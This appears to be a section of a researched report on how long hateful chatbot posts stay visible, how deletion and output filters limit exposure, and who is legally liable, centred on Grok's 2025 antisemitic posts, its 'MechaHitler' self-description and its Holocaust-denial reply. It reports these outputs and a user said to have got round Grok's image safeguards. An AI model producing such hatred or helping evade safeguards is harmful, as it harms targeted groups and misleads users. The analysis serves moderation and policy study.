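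In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) measured half-lives by fetching the view counts of about 5,000 tweets repeatedly for eleven hours, and once more after a day. The median tweet had half of its first day's views after 79.5 minutes. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) give estimates from another study: 24 minutes for Twitter, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. The two Twitter figures may differ because the studies counted different things. The table applies the formula to three of these half-lives.

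| Half-life | Seen after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 4 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes (Twitter, lower estimate) | 25% | 82% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 80 minutes (Twitter, by views) | 8% | 41% | 88% | 100% |
| 20 hours (Instagram) | 1% | 3% | 13% | 56% |

Tweets get a larger share of their views early on than the formula predicts. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, a typical tweet's view count grew by a factor of 3.75 between 20 minutes and 24 hours, so about 27% of the first day's views came in the first 20 minutes. The formula gives 16% for a half-life of 80 minutes. Views also continue for longer than it predicts, and about a third of tweets gained more than 10% in views between the first day and the third. The formula therefore somewhat overestimates how many views quick deletion prevents and somewhat underestimates how many late deletion prevents.

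An operator who waits for a complaint before deleting a post will nearly always miss the peak in views, which comes on average 72 seconds after a tweet appears. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of requests to verify posts on X, found that Grok's answers appeared a median of 59 seconds after the request.

### What a 24-hour deadline can prevent

View counts leave out the replies and reposts in which other people spread the hatred further. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled this spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. If a harmful post directly sets off *n* more on average, and each of those sets off *n* more, the total is 1 + *n* + *n*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *n*) as long as *n* is below 1. If moderators delete every harmful post after a fixed delay, each has time to set off only a smaller number, *m*. The share of harmful posts that deletion prevents is then:

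harm reduction = (*n* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

Suppose every post is deleted once half of its direct reactions have appeared. For a post with *n* = 0.8, the total falls from 5 posts to 1.67, a reduction of 67%. For a post with *n* = 0.2, it falls from 1.25 to 1.11, or 11%. Deletion therefore helps most against the posts that spread the most. The totals include the first post, which later deletion cannot prevent, and this lowers the percentage reduction when few posts follow.

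Schneider and Rizoiu fitted their model to tweets from the second half of 2022 about climate change denial or American nationalism. A post's half-life here is the time it takes to set off half of its direct reactions.

| | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 479,051 | 278,899 |
| Median *n* | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Median half-life | 7.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Harm reduction if deletion takes 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
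| Longest delay that still gives a 20% reduction | more than 24 hours | 2.2 hours |

In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, deleting a post after a day can still prevent reactions, even though the half-life is a few minutes, because it has a long tail of late reactions. With their figures, about 14% of the direct reactions to a #climatescam post and about 19% of those to an #americafirst post are still to come after a day. Each of those reactions could set off more. Under the halving formula, deletion after a day would prevent almost nothing.

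The result also assumes that moderators delete the harmful replies, each after the same delay. If they deleted only the first post, the reduction would be *n* − *m*, or about 10% for #climatescam and 9% for #americafirst. A chatbot's operator can often delete only the bot's posts, not users' replies to them. Neither topic is hate speech as such. The model also assumes that harmful posts spread like harmless ones on the same topic.

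Platforms often take much longer than a day to remove hate speech. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed a year of removal records that platforms had sent to a European Union database. They estimated that hate speech classed as illegal stayed up for an average of 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. They left out X because its data showed suspicious patterns.

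Truong and colleagues also simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts. When deletion took less than nine hours on average, it prevented 95% to 100% of the exposure to illegal posts. When it took a day, views and the number of people reached fell by only about 60%. Deletion looks more effective in these results than in the half-life formula, perhaps partly because the simulation removes a deleted message from every feed at once and nobody takes screenshots.

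Most of the delay in removing a hateful post seems to come before anyone notifies the platform. Platforms typically report acting within 24 hours of a notice, and a legal deadline that starts with the notice cannot shorten the time before it. A chatbot's operator can avoid that delay by checking the bot's replies before they go public.

### How long were Grok's posts visible?

The update that xAI blamed was live for 16 hours, but each post could have stayed up for a different length of time. A reply from the first night might have been visible for most of a day, and one from just before the shutdown for less than an hour. Posts also seem to have disappeared at different times. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* described one post as "now-deleted" while quoting other replies from the same thread.

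If a post's views had a half-life of 80 minutes, 41% of them would have come before a deletion at one hour, and practically all of them before a deletion at 16 hours. Nobody outside xAI can calculate the true figure, because the company published neither deletion times nor view counts.

An ordinary Grok reply may have a fairly small audience. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from threads involving the bot between March and October 2025. Excluding the post that started each thread, Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 54.5 for people's posts. But the posts of 8 July were far from ordinary. News reports and screenshots can bring new visitors to a post after its first audience has moved on. Deleting the post before they arrive prevents many more views than the formula predicts.

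### What deletion cannot reach

Some consequences of a hateful post remain after its operator has deleted it:

- Screenshots. Czopek was able to describe Grok's deleted posts because people had saved pictures of them.
- News reports and quotations. Most repeat the words in order to report or criticise them, but a reader can cut the quotation out and use it approvingly.
- Private chats. A user can forward the text to a group that the operator cannot see, or save it on a phone.
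- The experience of the people attacked. An Orrinite who has read that someone should clear her family out of the valley may still wonder which of her neighbours liked the post.
- The cause. The chatbot still has the same training, instructions and filter, so it can write something similar a minute later.

This last problem limits even very fast deletion. Suppose a faulty prompt makes a bot publish 100 hateful posts an hour, and staff delete each one after ten minutes. About 17 of them will be visible at any moment. With a half-life of one hour, each post still gets 11% of its potential views, so every hour of the fault does as much damage as about 11 posts left up. Staff need to stop the bot before they clean up.

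### How "MechaHitler" came back

Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July, and xAI began deleting the offensive posts that evening. According to Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025), the software engineer Riley Goodside posted on 13 July that Grok 4 Heavy had answered a question about its surname with the single word "Hitler".

xAI explained the answer two days later in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet. Its searches "picked up a viral meme" about the name "MechaHitler". The deleted posts did not need to be online for this to happen, because other people's jokes and reports about them were enough. Many of those people had probably repeated the name to mock or condemn it, but the chatbot answered as if it were a fact about itself.

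xAI changed the system prompt. For questions about Grok's own identity, the new text said that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the chatbot to avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users had found that they could simply request a search.

This repair covers only questions about Grok. Suppose a forum page still quotes a bot's deleted post about Orrinites and wells as proof that "even the AI admits it". Another chatbot could find that page while answering a question about water and repeat the accusation. The first bot's operator can't control this, so the second operator needs to filter its own bot's output.

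A filter that read only the reply would probably have missed the surname answer, because "Hitler" is also the correct answer to many history questions.

### Replies that disappear while the user is reading

Some chat services show a reply as the chatbot writes it and withdraw it if a filter flags it. Fortune (2025) describes how the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek wrote paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs, then replaced them with a stock sentence suggesting another subject. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* reports that when a user asked Microsoft's Copilot what the slang word "gyatt" meant, Copilot explained it, stopped mid-sentence and erased everything. An operator could withdraw hate speech in the same way, although the DeepSeek example is political censorship and the Copilot one looks like a false positive.

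Developers who build a chatbot on a large company's service can choose to show text before the filter has checked it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes. In the default mode, the software holds back each piece of text until the filter has checked it. In the asynchronous mode, the text appears immediately, and the filter's warning follows within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. Microsoft advises developers who use this mode to remove flagged text that the user can already see. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a similar option. According to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the filter blocks later pieces of the reply once it finds a problem, but this alone doesn't remove the earlier pieces from the screen.

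Microsoft has made the riskier mode easier to get. When Microsoft (2023) announced it, customers had to apply and be approved to use it. In its current guide, Microsoft lists all customers as eligible and suggests the mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. It recommends the default mode for chatbots that serve customers in regulated industries.

How much a user reads before the text disappears depends partly on where the hateful passage is. Suppose a chatbot writes 40 words a second and the user reads four. A thousand characters are about 170 words, which take the chatbot roughly four seconds to write, and in that time the user can read about 17 words. "Orrinites, as usual. Someone should clear them out of the valley" has 11 words, so the user would read all of it if it came at the start of a reply. If it came 100 words in, the user would still be on about the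 28th word when the text vanished.

Hateful text often appears early in a chatbot's reply. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled the harmful parts of thousands of chatbot replies and found them spread roughly evenly from beginning to end. Nearly half of the sentences in the harmful replies were harmful. If such a reply is withdrawn only after the chatbot has finished writing it, the user will often have already read the first harmful sentence.

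A withdrawn reply can also make a stronger impression than an ordinary one. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* quotes a user who asked DeepSeek whether Taiwan was a country and saw a refusal replace the answer. A user who sees an accusation against Orrinites vanish may conclude that the company is hiding something true. A short notice explaining that the reply was hateful and why the accusation is false would be better than a sudden change of subject.

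### Why operators should still delete

Deleting a hateful post is still worthwhile even when it happens late, because it prevents some views, including those from people who would find the post later through a search or a link. It also protects people the post attacks who have not yet seen it.

Deletion also matters because the company's own bot published the post. If the company leaves an attack on Orrinites on the bot's account after learning of it, readers can reasonably conclude that the company accepts it. The company withdraws that apparent approval more clearly if it replaces the post with a notice admitting the failure than if it deletes the post without explanation.

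Deleting a hateful post can also keep it out of the training data for future models. Grok learned partly from posts on X, so a hateful reply that stays online could be used to train a later version. Deletion prevents this only if it happens before the developer collects the data, and it doesn't remove users' replies that quote the post. The developer should therefore also search the training data for the deleted text and remove any copies.

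Deletion works best as a backup for an output filter. If a filter has a recall of 85% and the operator deletes everything it misses, the remaining exposure is:

remaining exposure = (1 − recall) × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

If views have a half-life of one hour and posts are deleted after an hour, the filter and deletion together leave 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%, of the views the hateful posts would otherwise have had. The filter alone would leave 15%, and deletion alone 50%. The calculation assumes that somebody notices every post the filter misses, which is unlikely for coded insults such as "lamp people".

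### Keeping the evidence

Once an operator has deleted a post, others can no longer check what it said, how many people saw it or what led to it. Somebody who received a threat may need the post to file a police complaint. Researchers need the posts to test whether filters would have caught them. It is also harder to tell genuine screenshots from forgeries without the original.

Deletion already leaves gaps in research on Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) started with 452,045 of the bot's replies from spring 2025 and ended with 169,137 complete pairs of a user's request and Grok's answer, for several reasons, including that some posts were no longer available. Migliarini and colleagues' collection covers July 2025, but they share the posts as identification numbers, partly to protect users' privacy. Other researchers must fetch the text from X again, so they will miss any posts that xAI has deleted,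 which may well include the ones they most want to study.

Outsiders can reduce this loss by saving posts while they are public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexual images that Grok made of people without their consent, used software to visit the bot's replies page at random times each day. It collected about two million conversations, including the earlier posts that often showed why a reply was harmful. The same method would work for hate speech, although it misses posts that appear and disappear between visits.

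The operator can keep a much better record, but it has an interest in not recording its own failures. When xAI deleted Grok's posts from X, which had the same owner, it removed evidence about its own product, unlike a platform that deletes a user's post. An operator should therefore save each post before deleting it, with the same context as for a user's report, and give a copy to an independent archive. The archive could restrict access to researchers, courts and the people attacked, to keep the posts out of public view.

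The public also needs a summary. The European Union's database of removals is a partial model, since its entries give the dates when a post appeared and when the platform acted. *Automated Transparency* (2024) used these dates to calculate an average delay of 3.9 days for posts published after the database opened. That figure is probably too low, because it excludes posts that were still online when the researchers collected the data. Truong and colleagues want platforms to add when they detected a post or received a notice about it, along with figures such as views and reshares.

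A similar record for a chatbot failure could state how many hateful posts the chatbot made, how many times they were viewed before deletion, how long each was online and what caused the failure, without repeating the text.

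## Who answers in law for a chatbot's incitement?

Courts have not settled who is liable when a chatbot incites hatred. The rules written for social media protect a company that stores other people's words and removes illegal ones after a complaint, but a chatbot's words come from its operator's own system. Two German courts have held companies directly responsible for false statements by their AI, one of them a post by Grok. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's role on X, which was still open in early December. In the United States, most hateful text is lawful, whether a person or a chatbot writes it.

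### Why the rules for hosts fit chatbots badly

Suppose a person posts on a social network that someone should clear the Orrinites out of the valley. The network is a host, a company that stores information for its users. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a host is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about, or that it removes promptly after finding out. Article 16 obliges hosts to give everyone an easy way to report content they consider illegal. Such a report, or notice, counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal analysis. This system is called notice and takedown.

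The system makes sense because the host did not write the post and cannot check everything its users upload, and the people attacked can take the author to court. If a chatbot writes the same sentence, the operator has chosen the model and its instructions, the operator's software has the whole reply before anyone reads it, and there may be no other author to take to court. The DSA defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of" a user. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has requested the answer but has not provided it.

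Notices also have the weaknesses of other user reports. They rarely come from private chats and often arrive after most of a post's audience has seen it. Removing one reply also does not stop the chatbot from writing another like it.

Notices still have some use against a chatbot that posts publicly. X stores Grok's posts as it stores anyone else's, so an Orrinite could report one under Article 16 and X would have to deal with the report. But xAI owns X, so X can hardly treat Grok as a third party whose posts it merely stores.

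### Did the user or the operator write it?

Operators can argue that the user asked for the text. Someone who has a chatbot write a speech against Orrinites and then posts it has used the chatbot much like a word processor, and people don't generally sue the makers of word processors over speeches written with them. Operators can also argue that they cannot foresee every reply and that they warn users about mistakes.

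xAI has taken a similar position over images. In July 2026 it sued a user whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal ones, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). An article on the French site Developpez.com, *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, interprets the suit as an attempt by xAI to present itself as the supplier of a neutral tool.

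An English court may have to consider who is responsible for a chatbot's output. On 3 June 2026 the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI over sexualised images of her generated with Grok. In *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the question as whether the user or the company made the images. Asato's claim relies on privacy and data protection law, so a ruling would give only indirect guidance on hate speech.

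The main argument against the operator is that it controls the model, the system prompt and the filter. A word processor does not add accusations of its own. How far the user shares responsibility should depend on what the user contributed:

| What the user did | Example | Source of the hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the words | Placed abuse in a profile and had the bot repeat it | The user |
| Asked for hatred | "Write a speech against the Orrinites" | The user's aim, the chatbot's wording |
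| Asked a leading question | Asked Grok which historical figure could best deal with the problem | Both |
| Asked an ordinary question | "Who fouled the well?" | The chatbot |

The operator's defence is strongest when the user supplied the words and very weak when the user asked an ordinary question. The defence is weaker in every case for a public bot, because the operator also publishes the output on its own account.

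Criminal law adds the problem of intent, because the EU's 2008 Framework Decision covers only intentional incitement. It also provides for holding a company liable when poor supervision by its managers has allowed someone under its authority to commit the offence for its benefit, but a chatbot is not a person who can commit an offence. A prosecutor would therefore need a person who meant to stir up hatred. A user who orders a hateful speech and posts it might qualify. An engineer who told a bot not to be afraid of offending people probably would not, because being careless does not amount to intent. A bot could therefore publish text to millions of people without anyone having committed a crime, even if the same text would be criminal coming from a person.

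### What German courts have decided

Civil courts can act without proof of intent. In Germany, a person or organisation can ask a court to forbid the repetition of an unlawful statement, even if whoever made it was not at fault.

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a German user on X with a list of organisations that it said relied heavily on state funding, including the campaign group Campact. Campact denied receiving any government money. In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court ordered xAI on 23 September not to repeat the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges held that xAI was responsible for the posts, even though an AI had written them, because it operated the account and had in any case adopted the posts as its own by presenting them there. They thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight because the bot described them as based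 on facts.

The Hamburg order is a fairly weak precedent because it is a preliminary injunction, the court explained xAI's responsibility in two sentences, and xAI submitted nothing in its defence, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* also notes.

Google did defend itself in Munich. The AI-written overview above its search results had wrongly linked two publishers to subscription scams. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, that it had to act only after notice of an obvious violation, and that users could check the links. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the court rejected these arguments for several reasons:

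- The overview contained claims that were in none of the linked pages.
- Google controlled the system and could have compared its text with the sources.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites over statements those websites had never made.
- The overview was understandable by itself and gave readers no reason to doubt it.

The court concluded that the overview was Google's own content and that neither the host's protection in Article 6 nor the notice-and-takedown rule for search engines applied. It suggested that a duty to check such text might begin only after a notice, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained and Google still had not checked the text.

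Google said that the disputed text no longer appeared, but the court granted the injunction because it could not rule out that the algorithms would produce the text again. To obey such an order, an operator has to prevent future versions of a statement, which an output filter might do but deletion cannot.

The Munich ruling is not final, and Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in early June. It treated AI overviews as a way of displaying search results and found that Google had no "decisive influence" over them. The Berlin case was a trademark dispute over cheap imitations of perfumes, and the AI had apparently summarised other websites fairly accurately. A bot that invents an accusation against Orrinites is closer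 to the Munich case, while one that accurately summarises a forum page might benefit from the Berlin reasoning.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that the operator is responsible, and cites further rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm. The court in Hamm allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give more authoritative guidance.

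None of these cases concerned hate speech. They protected particular organisations or businesses, whereas "Someone should clear them out of the valley" attacks a whole group. An individual Orrinite might find it harder to show that the sentence violated her own rights.

### What the Digital Services Act requires of large services

The DSA also requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks (Article 34). They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find (Article 35). *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the board of national regulators listed hate speech among the recurring risks in November 2025. The board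 stressed that these duties concern a service's design and large-scale effects, not individual posts.

These duties suit chatbots better than notices do, because a regulator only has to decide whether the company examined the danger and did enough about it, not who wrote a sentence. An output filter is an obvious measure, but the law does not require one. The duties leave compensation to other laws.

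On 19 September 2025, the European Commission sent X a request for information about Grok that covered its antisemitic output. Such a request gathers evidence and does not establish a breach. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, after users had made large numbers of sexualised images with Grok. It said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, including the spread of illegal content. The examples it gave were sexual images, not antisemitic posts. Illegal content can include incitement to hatred, but the announcement does not commit the Commission to a finding on the posts of July 2025.

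The investigation is separate from the fine that X received in December 2025.

| | The fine | The Grok investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 December 2025 | Opened 26 January 2026 |
| Subject | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers who wanted public data | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok |
| DSA articles | 25, 39 and 40 | 34, 35 and 42 |
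| Position in December 2026 | €120 million; X had challenged it in court | Still open |

After the fine, the Commission provisionally accepted X's plans for changes (dpa-AFX, *EU-Verfahren*, 2026). On 24 September 2026 the American government applied to support X's challenge at the EU's General Court (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). A victory for X would not decide whether the company had controlled Grok's hate speech.

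In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) still treated the Grok investigation as undecided on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and argues that X should have included it because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If companies can leave a chatbot out of their reports, Article 34 will do little about what the chatbot writes.

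Vergnolle also notes that sexual images of children are the easiest case, because their illegality is least in doubt. Failure to enforce the law there would be a bad sign for hate speech, where regulators and companies can disagree about almost every borderline text. According to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the Commission could impose measures on X during its investigation or accept binding promises from the company.

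Most chatbots are not part of a very large social network. ChatGPT came under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is uncertain. If it does not, these duties may not cover a hateful answer that ChatGPT writes without searching.

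### Turkey, Poland and France

Turkey acted within a day of Grok's worst posts. On 9 July 2025 the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace in Ankara ordered about 50 of the bot's posts blocked for insulting the president, the founder of the republic and religious values, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The court cited national security and public order. X removed some of the posts and made others inaccessible in Turkey, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*.

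In July, bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* reported a nationwide ban on Grok, which nevertheless remained accessible. A later, narrower order covered Grok's whole X account under Article 8/A of Turkey's Law No. 5651, which permits restrictions to protect national security and public order. X had not complied when bianet reported the order.

These orders restricted access to the text but did not settle who was liable for it. They also went well beyond hate speech by covering insults to a president.

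Grok had also insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. On 9 July 2025 the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said Poland would report the matter to the Commission and ask it to investigate. Poland took this route because the Commission, not national regulators, enforces the DSA's special duties for the largest platforms. The Commission sent its request for information ten weeks later, but its announcement in January does not mention Poland's complaint.

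The French case is the closest to hate speech. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 makes it a crime to deny the Nazis' crimes against humanity. Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing inquiry into X, and on 3 February 2026 police searched the company's Paris office, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

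Musk did not attend questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges were taking over the inquiry. It asked them to place xAI, X Corp, Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had denied the initial accusations in July 2025 and called the inquiry politically motivated. The Reuters report mentions algorithms, data and sexual images but not Holocaust denial, so it is unclear how important the Auschwitz posts now are to the case.

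*Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. That step would not be a finding of guilt. If the case reaches trial with the Auschwitz posts included, the judges may have to decide whether a company or its managers can commit a speech crime through a chatbot.

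### The unsettled position in the United States

Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for "information provided by another information content provider". Unlike the European rule for hosts, this protection generally applies even after someone complains. But the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot composes a new accusation, its operator seems at least partly responsible. An operator could reply that the model draws on other people's writing and answers a user's request. That argument is strongest when the bot only repeats a user's words.

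For hatred against a group, Section 230 may matter less than the First Amendment. Under the *Brandenburg* test, the call to clear the Orrinites out of the valley would probably be lawful unless it was meant to cause imminent violence and likely to do so. An operator would therefore face little legal risk even without Section 230. Section 230 matters more when a bot makes false and damaging claims about a named person.

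It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech. Her decision was preliminary and does not bind other courts. Even if a chatbot has no right to speak, its operator may claim that the choices behind its answers are expression, and users may claim a right to receive those answers.

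### Should the law require a filter?

Critics of compulsory filtering object that it would suppress lawful speech. A company that faces penalties for publishing hateful replies, but none for blocking harmless ones, has a reason to block too much. In the earlier example of a million replies, moving from the middle threshold to the low one stopped ten more hateful replies and blocked 39,996 more harmless ones. If each blocked harmless reply costs the operator one cent in lost business, the move costs about €400, or €40 for each additional hateful reply it stops. The lower threshold is then cheaper for the operator if the expected penalty per published hateful reply is above €40. If one such reply in a thousand led to a fine, a fine of just over €40,000 would be enough.

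The blocked answers would harm users, probably most of all people who ask about minorities. They might never learn that a filter had blocked an answer, so they could not appeal.

Governments can also use rules against harmful content to protect themselves. The Turkish orders show that a court can invoke public order against insults to a president. Another Turkish order blocked Grok posts and 177 news reports, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. A legally required filter would let a government with similar aims stop such text before anyone could read it or challenge the decision.

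Supporters of compulsory filtering can reply that a filter on a company's own bot does not silence a person, since somebody who wants to call Orrinites dishonest can still write the sentence without help. LG München I gave Google's free-speech interest less weight for a similar reason. It saw the AI's opinions as the result of an algorithm and mainly an expression of Google's business activity, not of anyone's conviction.

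This reply is more convincing for a public bot than for a private assistant, because a private assistant's users have a real interest in its answers, even if the chatbot has none in giving them.

A legal duty could take account of both a filter's false positives and its false negatives. Article 35 already requires measures to be proportionate and to respect fundamental rights, including free expression. A regulator could therefore ask an operator to report both, broken down by group and language. It could also require the operator to tell users when a filter has blocked an answer and to let them ask a person to review the decision.
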